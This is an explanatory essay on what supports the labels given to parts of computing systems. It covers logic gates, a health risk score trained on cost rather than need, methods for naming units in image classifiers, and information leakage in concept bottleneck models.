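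Shagrir accepts that answer for the simple gate but gives a harder case, a gate with three voltage ranges. Its output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise. The arm moves fast on high, slowly on medium and not at all on low. If only fast movement counts, medium belongs with low and the gate computes AND. If any movement counts, medium belongs with high and the gate computes OR. The wiring and the arm's behaviour are the same in both cases. Harbecke and Shagrir conclude that context plays an essential part in determining what a system computes, and that a full computational explanation need not trace the causal steps between the system and its context.

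The example shows that wiring can leave open which function a device computes, but meaning may not be the only thing that can settle it. The arm's purpose might also settle it, since any movement counts if slow movement is enough to lift the load. Frances Egan, who regards content as a gloss on the computation, holds a similar view. Shagrir objects in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that if content is a gloss and helps determine which function a device computes, then the computation is partly a gloss too. Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the relevant outside facts are causal facts about voltages and behaviour, not facts about what represents what.

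Two philosophers on the mechanistic side avoid the choice. Joe Dewhurst holds that the computation is just the pattern in the first three columns of the table, and that people add the descriptions AND and OR. A serious drawback of this view is that two gates from the same factory perform different computations if they switch at slightly different voltages. Dimitri Coelho Mollo reduces this problem by grouping together all the voltages that a device responds to in the same way, so a gate that runs on water pressure can perform the same computation as an electrical one. But he also places the logical description at least one step above the computation, so on his account "this is an AND gate" does not, strictly speaking, state what the gate computes.

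All sides agree that the voltages alone don't favour AND over OR, and this agreement is more useful for judging labels than the dispute. To find out which boundary label is right, an engineer has to look outside the circuit, for example at the buttons, the siren or the purpose of the arm.

### What holds boundary labels in place in a trained model

A trained model comes with more of these outside facts than a bare gate does. The most important concern the recorded data, the training target and how people use the output.

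The river network's input label "rain" is based on recorded data, so anyone who doubts it can check the gauge's records. The label still depends on the instrument, and a frozen gauge records no rain during a storm.

The label "flow" is based on the training target, a column of measured flows. If that column had held the river's temperature instead, training would have produced different weights. This connection is stronger than any the gate has, because the model's weights depend partly on what the target column recorded.

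How people use an output can also support its label. Suppose an email filter outputs 1 for spam and 0 for everything else. Anyone who claims that 1 means "legitimate" has to explain why people marked junk messages with a 1 in the training examples, and why the mail program moves every message that scores 1 into the junk folder. The gate could be read either way until someone connected it to a press or a siren, but "spam" is the only reasonable reading of the filter's 1, given what people built and how they use it.

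Internal units normally lack this support. The river network's h1 has no recorded values and no target column, and no dam operator acts on it. A designer who wants a built-in label for h1 has to supply a column of values for it as a second target.

So labels on inputs and outputs are usually better supported, and they explain what the model predicts and from which data. A user who knows that the river network predicts flow from rain and temperature knows which measurements to supply and where to check the forecast. The user also knows that snow depth, which is not an input, can affect a forecast only to the extent that it is reflected in the rain and temperature data. After a few runs, the user can use the labels to make statements such as "on a mild day, another 10 mm of rain raises the forecast by 5".

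Labels on inputs and outputs leave out how the model gets from one to the other. An engineer can make an AND gate from one of Shagrir's circuits or from two NAND gates in a row, with the second inverting the first one's output, and the input and output labels are the same for both. They are also the same for the river network and the single-unit network that matches it on mild days. People who want to know whether a model will keep working under new conditions often need to know how it reaches its answers, so they also label its internal parts.

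### A score for need that predicted cost

A model's data, target and use normally support the same output label. When they do not, the label can be wrong even though the model does exactly what its makers trained it to do. The best-known case is a commercial risk score that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex chronic illnesses specially trained nurses and extra appointments, in the hope of preventing emergencies.

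Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* describes how the software scored every patient. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified for the programmes automatically. For those from the 55th to the 96th, the decision depended on input from their doctor. The programmes were meant for the patients with the greatest need, so a high score was taken to mean that someone was likely to become very ill.

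Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan tested that reading in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019). According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, they had records for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. They compared each patient's score with the patient's health history, then looked at Black and white patients with similar scores.

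"Health need" was the wrong label for the score. If the score measured need, patients with the same score would be about equally ill, but among patients whom the software put at very high risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. "Expected cost" was a correct label, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar health-care costs.

This happened because the developers had trained the model to predict what a patient would cost, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients who are equally ill. Suppose, for example, that each chronic illness leads to $2,500 of treatment for people with easy access to care and $2,000 for people without it. A person with four illnesses and easy access costs $10,000, and so does a person with five illnesses and poor access. A perfect predictor of cost gives them the same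 score, although the second person has 25% more illnesses.

This could happen without anyone being careless. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, Obermeyer (2024) points out that health datasets have no variable called "future health needs". He told Scientific American that cost is available in many datasets and needs no cleaning. Sick people also generally cost more. Saving money was one purpose of these programmes, and cost was arguably the right target for that purpose, but health systems presented and used the score as a guide to who needed help.

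Of the patients who qualified automatically, 17.7% were Black, and the researchers calculated that the figure would have been 46.5% without the bias. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, so a hospital that compared only those two shares would have found them over-represented in the programme and seen no cause for concern. Only someone who checked the score against illness could see the mistake. That check was also imperfect, because the count of chronic illnesses comes from medical records, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. This would probably make the true gap wider than the measured one.

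### After the study

The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which found the same bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried other targets. Chicago Booth reports that a combination of predicted cost and predicted chronic conditions reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. They could instead have kept the model and renamed the score "expected cost". Patients' scores would have stayed the same, but hospitals might have reconsidered what they were using them for.

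Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argued in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that a badly measured target is a distinct source of bias and harder to detect than others. The hospital case suggests why, since the model passed the usual check, which only compares predictions with the recorded target.

After the study, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to executives at major insurers. The study had not named the product, but at a hearing in February 2024, Wyden (2024) identified its developer as Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. Obermeyer told the same hearing that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, and that many models that predict cost were still sold as predictors of "health risks" or "health needs". He wanted the government to stop developers from making such claims and to test each model's accuracy on its stated target, with separate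 results for protected groups. Output labels have an advantage over internal ones here, because such tests don't require anyone to look inside the model. (Obermeyer co-founded a company that offers evaluations of this kind for free.) Both demands are needed because the 2019 score would have passed an accuracy test as a predictor of cost, but if it had been labeled that way, hospitals would have had to decide whether cost was what they wanted to predict.

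A wrong output label also misleads people about which inputs a model should have. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, showed that extra information can improve predictions of the recorded target and worsen predictions of the thing people care about. The argument is short. Let S be the best prediction of cost from a patient's current illnesses, and let D be the adjustment that further inputs, such as past spending, make to it. D averages zero among patients with the same illnesses. If Y is the patient's true need, on the same scale, then adding the inputs changes the average squared error by

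E[(S + D − Y)²] − E[(S − Y)²] = E[D²] − 2·E[D·Y]

where E stands for the average over patients. When Y is cost instead of need, E[D·Y] equals E[D²], the change is −E[D²], and the extra inputs can only help. But suppose that, among patients with the same illnesses, high past spending mostly reflects good access to care and has little to do with future need. Then E[D·Y] is close to zero, the change is positive, and the larger model is worse at finding people who need help.

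Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on synthetic data that Obermeyer's group had released, which imitated the patterns in the real records. They trained two models to predict cost. One had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and the other had only the 128 of these that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model would have enrolled more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and more Black patients. It still predicted cost, so its output label was no more accurate than the larger model's, but leaving out the other inputs made it better at identifying patients in need.

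The same problem arises wherever the outcome of interest goes unrecorded. Courts use tools to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, but these tools are trained on arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do. No dataset contains the true outcome, so a court cannot test the label "risk of reoffending" against it, whereas a hospital can at least count diagnoses. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore had to simulate the outcome, and whether adding the neighbourhood as an input helped or hurt depended on what they assumed about crime in heavily policed areas.

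Software may help to choose among recorded outcomes. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method called AEquity on the hospital data, using a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the total. The paper compares total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible targets, and reports that a sample of this size is enough to identify the least biased one. AEquity can only rank outcomes that have been recorded.

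A US federal rule from late 2023 required developers of certified health-record software to publish 31 facts about how they built, validated and maintained each predictive tool. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first federal transparency requirement for such tools. In January 2026 the government proposed to withdraw much of the rule. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a summary from the office that certifies the software, says the proposal would fully remove these "model card" requirements to reduce burden and costs for developers and providers. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label in a February letter about the proposal. In August the Regulatory Review still described the change as about to happen. A disclosure that names the training target would let a hospital see,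 before buying a "risk score", that the number predicts spending.

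## Naming units in image classifiers

An image classifier is a network that takes in a picture's pixels and outputs a class, such as "kitchen" or "bedroom". The training examples support the class names, but they record no values for the units between the pixels and the output, so names for those units need other evidence. At first, researchers looked at the pictures that made a unit most active and noted what those pictures had in common. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this work. They gathered pictures in which people had already marked where about 1,200 concepts appear, and named each unit after the concept whose marked regions best matched the regions where the unit was active.

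### How Network Dissection works

The method applies to convolutional networks, in which a unit repeats the same calculation at many positions across a picture. This produces a grid of activations, called an activation map, which shows where in the picture the unit responded. Naming a unit takes six steps.

1. Assemble the annotated pictures. Bau and colleagues merged several existing collections into one, called Broden. Most of its labels apply to single pixels, and a pixel can have several. A black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".
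2. Run every picture through the trained network and record the unit's activation map.
3. Find the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the pictures. Positions above this value count as active.
4. Enlarge the map to the size of the picture, which gives a region of active pixels.
5. Compare the active region with the marked region for every concept, and compute how well they overlap.
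6. Give the unit the name of the concept with the highest overlap, provided that the overlap is more than 0.04.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them. Suppose a unit is active on 400 pixels, the concept "lamp" covers 500, and 180 pixels belong to both. Adding 400 and 500 counts the shared pixels twice, so the union is 720:

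IoU = 180 / (400 + 500 − 180) = 180 / 720 = 0.25

In practice the method adds up the shared pixels and the unions over the whole collection before dividing.

The threshold of 0.04 is low. In the example, 35 shared pixels would be enough to label the unit "lamp", even though more than nine-tenths of its active pixels would show something else. Freiesleben (2023) complains in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that Bau and colleagues never justify the threshold, and that even their best examples reach only about 0.3.

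The complaint is fair, but step 3 limits how high the scores can go. Suppose a concept covers 5% of all pixels. The unit's active region covers about 0.5%, so even if every active pixel lies inside the concept, the IoU is only 0.1. An active region scattered at random would score about 0.005. A score of 0.04 is therefore well above chance and shows that the unit responds preferentially to the concept, though it may also respond to other things.

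Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the names. Raters saw 15 pictures with the unit's most active patches highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of the patches. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters agreed with a person's description of 194 of the 256 units. For these units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names, and a second group accepted 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, the acceptance rates were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that units detect there. Some disagreements were about which description to use. For one unit, the method chose "crosswalk", which is a set of parallel lines, where a person had written "horizontal lines".

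### Rotating the units

If people can name almost anything, a successful name reveals little about the network. Szegedy and colleagues had already suggested something close to this when they found that random mixtures of units were as easy to interpret as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues tested the idea by mixing the units of a trained layer and naming the mixtures.

A case with two units shows what mixing does. Let u1 respond to dogs and u2 to cars, and define two new units:

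v1 = 0.6·u1 + 0.8·u2

v2 = −0.8·u1 + 0.6·u2

This change rotates the axes of a plot of u1 against u2. A dog picture with u1 = 10 and u2 = 0 gives v1 = 6 and v2 = −8. A car picture with u1 = 0 and u2 = 10 gives v1 = 8 and v2 = 6. The new unit v1 responds to both pictures, so neither "dog" nor "car" describes it well. The change loses no information, because u1 = 0.6·v1 − 0.8·v2 and u2 = 0.8·v1 + 0.6·v2.

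Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet to recognise places, then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all 256. They counted how many different concepts matched at least one unit. The rotated layer had 80% fewer than the original, and with partial rotations the number fell gradually as the angle grew.

The rotated layer was exactly as good as the original at telling pictures apart. Write f(x) for the layer's activations on picture x, g for the rest of the network, and Q for the rotation. The original output is g(f(x)). Now put a step in front of g that undoes the rotation, so that g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), where Qᵀ is the reverse of Q. Then

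g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

for every picture. This is a larger version of rescaling h1 in the river network.

The result can be read as support for naming units. If the names came only from a large vocabulary and generous scoring, the rotated units would have received about as many as the original units. They received fewer, so the names reflect something about the axes that training produced. A plausible reason is that each unit in such a network sets its own negative values to zero during training, which treats the units' axes differently from other directions.

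The other reading is that a layer can work whether or not anyone can name its units. The network's accuracy cannot depend on having nameable units, because the rotated version has far fewer of them and gives the same answers. This also happens without artificial rotation. Bau and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training. It had substantially fewer unique detectors than the original, and its accuracy was 50.5%, against 50.0%. Freiesleben cites later experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who added a training term that controlled how strongly units favoured some classes over others. Discouraging this preference sometimes improved performance, while encouraging it made performance worse.

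The two readings are compatible, because the first is about where in the layer to look for concepts and the second is about whether the network needs them there. The rotation doesn't show whether the network uses the concept "dog" at all, since whatever information u1 held is still in the rotated layer, spread over several units. However, Bau and colleagues found that networks with more object detectors tended to do better when reused to recognise human actions, although the network that did best had fewer object detectors than a version of the same design trained on places.

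### Names depend on the annotated pictures

Network Dissection can only assign names of concepts labelled in the Broden dataset. If a unit responds to something that Broden lacks, the method will either leave the unit unnamed or give it the name of the closest labelled concept. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, connects this limit to philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen's argument that the best hypothesis in a limited set may still be false, because the true one may not be in the set.

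In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) named 123 units of one network twice, using two different parts of Broden. The network was trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. They used ADE20k, which has 19,733 pictures, for one set of names and Pascal, which has 10,103, for the other. The two names were very different for 60 of the 123 units.

| Unit | Name from ADE20k (IoU) | Name from Pascal (IoU) |
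|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

The differences in the first two rows are harmless, and Ramaswamy and colleagues count those units among the ones that kept the same or a similar name. The names in the other rows would lead people to expect different things of the same unit. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether such units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one concept, as unit 239 would if it responded to both pool tables and horses. Later versions of the method give polysemantic units compound names such as "cat OR dog". The name from one collection usually scored below 0.04 on the other, which counts against this explanation. Unit 239 may still respond to some shape or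 texture that pool tables have in one collection and horses in the other, and that neither collection has a label for.

The collections also differ in content. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using annotated pictures that resemble the network's training pictures. This makes a name more relevant to the network's normal use, but also limits it to pictures of that kind.

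Users can also avoid a fixed vocabulary by defining a concept with their own examples. TCAV, a method by Kim and colleagues, takes pictures with and without the concept and finds the direction in a layer's activations that best separates them. But when Ramaswamy and colleagues used two picture collections to find directions for the same 32 concepts, the average cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.078, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Each direction separated its own pictures fairly well, but with so many dimensions, many different directions may do so. A direction labelled "ceiling" can therefore separate pictures with and without ceilings even if the network doesn't use that direction.

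Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether accurately named concepts play the role that an explanation assigns to them. Explaining the answer "bathroom" by saying that the network detected a toilet, a shower and a bathtub assumes that the parts are easier to learn than the whole. When the researchers trained simple classifiers on another network's activations, all the concepts in one such explanation were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself, so the network might recognise the room by some easier cue. The concepts also did little to help people predict the network's output. Participants who saw explanations made of eight concepts predicted it correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those who saw example pictures, and results varied widely between participants.

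### Pictures tuned until people can read them

Feature visualisation does not use annotated pictures. In the 2017 version by Olah and colleagues, a program starts with an arbitrary image and changes it step by step to increase the activation of a chosen unit. The unit responds strongly to the final image, and a person then decides what the image depicts.

Images produced by optimisation without further constraints often make no sense to people. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues used this kind of optimisation to picture patterns of activation across a whole layer. When they adjusted the pixels directly, the images looked like noise. The images became readable when they built them from waves of different frequencies and shifted them slightly at each step, as Olah and colleagues had done.

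Such adjustments are reasonable if the aim is a picture that people can discuss. The resulting image still activates the unit, which is a fact about the network. But the noise also activated the unit, and the researchers set it aside because nobody could interpret it. The remaining images' resemblance to cats or cars is therefore weak evidence that the unit stands for something people have a word for.

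The choice of settings can also affect the name. Freiesleben reproduces three images that Olah and colleagues made for a single unit, using slightly different starting points and objectives. People may see cat heads in one, the fronts of cars in another and the bodies of bees in the third. Olah and colleagues concluded that the unit was polysemantic, while Freiesleben asks how anyone can be sure that it has a meaning at all. On either view, a single image would have been misleading, since anyone who saw only the first would have called it a cat unit.

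### Testing the scores

A unit's name needs a score for how well it fits, but the score may be faulty. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes sanity checks for such scores. A tester deliberately damages the concept labels and checks whether the score changes. If it doesn't, the score can't be used to tell a good label from a bad one.

In an invented example, a unit is active on 50 of 1,000 pictures, and all 50 show dogs. Another 50 pictures show dogs but do not activate it. The tester then adds the label "dog" to 100 pictures that contain no dog and do not activate the unit.

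| Score for the name "dog" | Correct labels | With 100 false labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active pictures labelled "dog" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IoU, counting pictures instead of pixels | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Correlation | 0.69 | 0.46 |

Correlation here has its usual definition:

ρ = average of (a − mean of a)(c − mean of c) / (σa · σc)

where a is the unit's activation on a picture, c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not, and σ is the standard deviation of each.

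The score in the first row does not change, because it leaves out every picture that fails to activate the unit. The labels "animal" and "thing" would also get a perfect score. Researchers measure roughly this score when they show raters only the pictures that activate a unit most, as Bau and colleagues did in their human check. This method also misses much of the unit's effect on the output, which is spread quite evenly over all inputs, according to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024).

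In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues used correlation to compare the main naming methods. Raters looked at 15 pictures at a time and selected those that showed the concept. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), explains why nobody had done this before. Checking one name for one unit on every picture would cost about $600. Raters also made mistakes about 13% of the time, so most of their positive reports would be wrong for rare concepts. If 10 pictures in 1,000 showed a lizard, they would find about 9 of them and wrongly report about 129 others. The researchers therefore chose more of the pictures that were likely to affect the result, and used several ratings of each picture to estimate the probability that it showed the concept.

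Even the best methods reached correlations of only about 0.2, which means a linear prediction from the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Part of the shortfall may arise because a yes-or-no concept cannot match a unit that responds by degrees. Recent methods in which a language model writes the description did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to the language models focusing on the pictures that activate a unit most, which makes their descriptions too specific. In the 2025 version, the best results overall came from a method that describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat.

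*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a unit's name on new pictures. The method selects units that respond much more strongly to a few pictures than to typical ones. It groups the most active patches of those pictures and proposes concepts for each group. An image generator then produces pictures of each concept, and the method measures how often they strongly activate the unit. For unit 162 in one network, the method proposed both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" from the original pictures. The rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat, so "small round beards" was probably the wrong name.

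Ji and colleagues report an average rate of 86.29% for their names, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that uses a model trained to match pictures with text. The comparison favors the new method because it removes names that do badly on the same test. In the network's final layer, each unit stands for a known class, so researchers can compare the automatic name with the correct one. The two methods performed almost equally on that layer, scoring 0.791 and 0.787 on one measure of similarity.

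The test can also pass a name that is too narrow. If a unit responds to all dogs, generated pictures of poodles will activate it nearly every time, so "poodle" will pass. Checking the pictures that activate the unit most can pass a name that is too broad, such as "animal". A name that passes both tests is better supported than one that passes only one, although "poodle" could still pass both if most of those pictures happened to show poodles.

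### Units or other directions

All these methods assume that a single unit is the right thing to name. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) challenges this assumption for AlexNet by comparing units with principal components. The first principal component is the direction in which a layer's activations vary most from picture to picture. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones.

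A few principal components accounted for much of the variation. The researchers also removed components or units from each layer and measured the loss of accuracy, and found that the most important components strongly affected what the network did. In a study with human participants, these components were significantly easier to interpret than the most important units. This result is notable because an earlier paper, *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), had described poor interpretability as a major drawback of principal components.

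This is compatible with the rotation experiment, where Bau and colleagues rotated the units' axes at random and most of the names were lost. Principal components come from the layer's own activity, so units can be easier to name than random directions and still harder to name than carefully chosen ones.

Principal components do not always work best. In their 2020 paper, Dey and colleagues tried the technique on artificial filters whose three properties they knew in advance. It found the filters' frequency and phase but missed their orientation, perhaps because the components must be at right angles to each other. A related technique without that requirement found all three. According to a survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), principal components also did worse than most alternatives in recent benchmarks for detecting concepts and steering models. The AlexNet result therefore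 gives reason to doubt that units are the natural parts to name, but less reason to replace them with principal components in other networks.

### Does the unit hold the concept?

Bau and colleagues found a unit in a scene classifier that responds to planes and helps the network recognise airfields and hangars. They described the network as having learned the concept "airplane". Räz objects that this description requires human interpretation. People see a plane in the image region that activates the unit, but the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. He relates this to W. V. Quine's argument that no set of examples settles what a word refers to, since the same examples fit several meanings.

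Someone who names units can reply in two ways. First, the descriptions make different predictions. A striped steel pipe should activate a detector of shiny tubes but not a detector of planes, and image generators can easily produce pictures of such a pipe. Such tests can eliminate particular rivals, though there will always be others that nobody has tried. Second, Quine was writing about human language. If his argument shows that a network has no definite concept of a plane, it may show the same about people, who nevertheless manage to teach each other the word.

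Räz still thinks the methods provide evidence that networks learn real relations between concepts, for instance that cats and dogs both have fur. He recommends applying several methods to the same concept, because independent methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. But people choose the examples for TCAV and interpret the images from feature visualisation. If they think in terms of planes in both cases, the agreement does little to rule out that the network has learned to detect a shiny tube instead. Räz also suggests testing the methods on artificial images whose intermediate concepts are also labelled. This deals with the problem better, because the tester can control which features occur together.

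Under Freiesleben's stricter standard, a part of a network represents a concept only if the part is active when the concept is present and if removing or changing the part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

Freiesleben argues that single units do badly on both. The overlaps are low, only about a quarter of the concepts in Broden match any unit in the network with the most detectors, and 37 units in that network share the name "airplane". In a follow-up study by Zhou and colleagues, removing units had little effect on overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on particular classes by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make the network only slightly worse at detecting airplanes.

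That inference goes beyond the evidence he cites, which concerns how much accuracy falls when units are removed, not what happens without these 37. If many units respond to planes, the others may compensate for the loss of one, so we would expect a small effect even if the name is right. A decisive test would be to remove all 37 at once, remove 37 other units for comparison, and see whether the network gets worse at recognising airfields and hangars in particular. The results of Zhou and colleagues already point in this direction, since removing units damaged accuracy on particular classes more than overall accuracy. But defending the name by appealing to 37 units working together means conceding much of Freiesleben's point, because he accepts that networks may learn some human concepts but doubts that they store them in single units.

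Most of the evidence about names concerns only what activates a unit. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) states that its comparison covers how the input affects the unit's activation, and that testing the activation's effect on the output will need different methods. Ji and colleagues call their generated pictures an intervention, but they change the network's input and measure the unit's response. They do not test how changing the unit affects the network's output.

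## Labels fixed before training: concept bottlenecks and river models

An analyst can name the units of a trained network only if training has produced units that correspond to something nameable. A designer can instead build the labels in before training. The best-known design of this kind is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested on knee x-rays and photographs of birds (*Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020).

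The model has two parts. The first scores the x-ray on each named concept, such as "bone spur". The second computes the answer from those scores alone. During training, radiologists' ratings serve as the correct scores for every concept. After training, the model needs only the x-ray.

Write g for the part that scores the concepts and f for the part that computes the answer. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise, over all examples, the sum of

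L(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where x is the input, y is the correct answer, cⱼ is the correct value of concept j, and L and Lⱼ measure errors. The number λ sets how much an error in a concept counts. If it is close to zero, little holds the scores to their names. Koh and colleagues also trained the parts separately. In sequential training, g learns the concepts first and f then learns from g's scores. In independent training, f learns from the correct concept values and receives g's scores only when the model is in use.

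The following numbers are invented. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 3 and f computes

severity = 0.2 + 1.5 · (bone spur) + 1.0 · (narrow joint space)

The model scores an x-ray 0.9 for a bone spur and 0.2 for a narrow joint space, and from these scores it predicts a severity of 1.75. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes the 0.9 to 0, which lowers the predicted severity to 0.4. Her edit corrects the prediction and shows how much the spur score contributed to it, but not what removing a real spur would do for a patient, because she changed only a value inside the model.

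Koh and colleagues used 36,369 x-rays labeled with ten concepts and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species labeled with 112 concepts. On the x-rays, the joint model had a root mean square error of 0.418 grades, slightly better than an ordinary network's 0.441. On the birds, it misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. It got about 3% of the bird concepts wrong, while linear classifiers predicting the same concepts from an ordinary network's activations got 9% wrong. Correcting two concepts reduced the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

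Built-in labels also helped when the backgrounds of the pictures changed. The researchers pasted each species onto its own kind of background and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds and the joint model 48%. The joint model presumably did better because species with different backgrounds share concepts such as wing colour.

In one x-ray model, however, which was trained with very little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01), replacing the concept scores with the correct values made the predictions slightly worse. The part of the model that computed the answer had evidently learned to use information in the scores other than the concepts they were named after.

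### How a correct score can carry extra information

Suppose two species both have blue wings, and a model gives "blue wing" a score of 0.61 for every photograph of the first species and 0.64 for every photograph of the second. Both scores mean "yes", so the model makes no mistakes about the concept. But the rest of the model can compute

z = 100 · (score − 0.625)

and turn z into a probability of the second species, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). For the first species z is −1.5 and the probability is 18%. For the second, z is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. The model distinguishes the species with a unit whose label is true of both. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that a concept's score carries information beyond the value of the concept.

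A user can now make the model's prediction worse by correcting a score. If she sees that a bird of the first species has a plainly blue wing and raises the score from 0.61 to 1, z becomes 37.5 and the model gives the second species a probability of almost 1.

Leakage can occur even when g has never seen the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used pictures of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, with no 4s or 5s. They trained g on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and only then trained f to tell odd from even using the two scores. The correct value of both concepts was "no" for every picture, so the correct values could not help with the task. The model was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

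Even when no picture shows a 4, "is a 4" scores can help predict whether a digit is odd or even, because they also reflect how far each picture lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". That distance varies from digit to digit. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the scores roughly preserved the order of the pictures along their main direction of variation, and position along that direction predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

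In another of their experiments, the best possible result with honest labels is easy to work out. Three independent yes-or-no concepts are each true half the time, and the answer is "yes" if at least two are true. The model has named units for only two of them. If both are true the answer is certainly "yes", if neither is true it is certainly "no", and if they differ it depends on the missing concept. Take a random "yes" case and a random "no" case. Each is ambiguous half the time, so a quarter of such pairs are ties. Ranking by the true labels and splitting ties evenly therefore puts the "yes" case first with probability

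1 − ½ · ¼ = 0.875

which matches the figure the researchers measured for a network given the true labels. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Information about the third concept had passed through units named after the other two.

Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model a spare unnamed unit for the missing concept, but the unit did not reliably represent it, and the named units still leaked. Removing the correlations between concepts did not stop the leakage either, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other. A modest number of answers to random, meaningless questions about the digits captured a surprising amount of information even when rounded to 0 or 1, which removes differences like 0.61 versus 0.64.

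In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues tested models on the knee x-rays, giving them one named concept at a time. They compared the results with predictions made from that concept's true value.

| Source of the prediction | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential model | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
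| Independent model | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten, and much better than the true value of that one concept would allow, so its single unit must have held much more information than the concept it was named after. The independent model did about as well as the true concept would allow, because f was trained only on correct values and could not learn what small differences in the scores meant. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended.

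### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two measures of leakage. One compares what a concept's score reveals about the answer with what its true value reveals. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives it in this form:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ is the score, c is the true value and y is the answer. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the two blue-winged species are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. The true concept is the same for both, so I(c; y) is 0. The score identifies the species exactly, so I(ĉ; y) is 1 bit and leakage is 1, the maximum. The other measure compares the mutual information between two concepts' scores with the mutual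 information between their true values.

Parisini and colleagues report that the measures predict well how models respond to corrections, but a low value can still be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found leakage of 0.052 in an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.098 in a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a mixture of two vectors instead of a single number. A third design scored only 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts. These figures come from one training run per design, but they don't need to be precise to show that a model can score low by ignoring its concepts.

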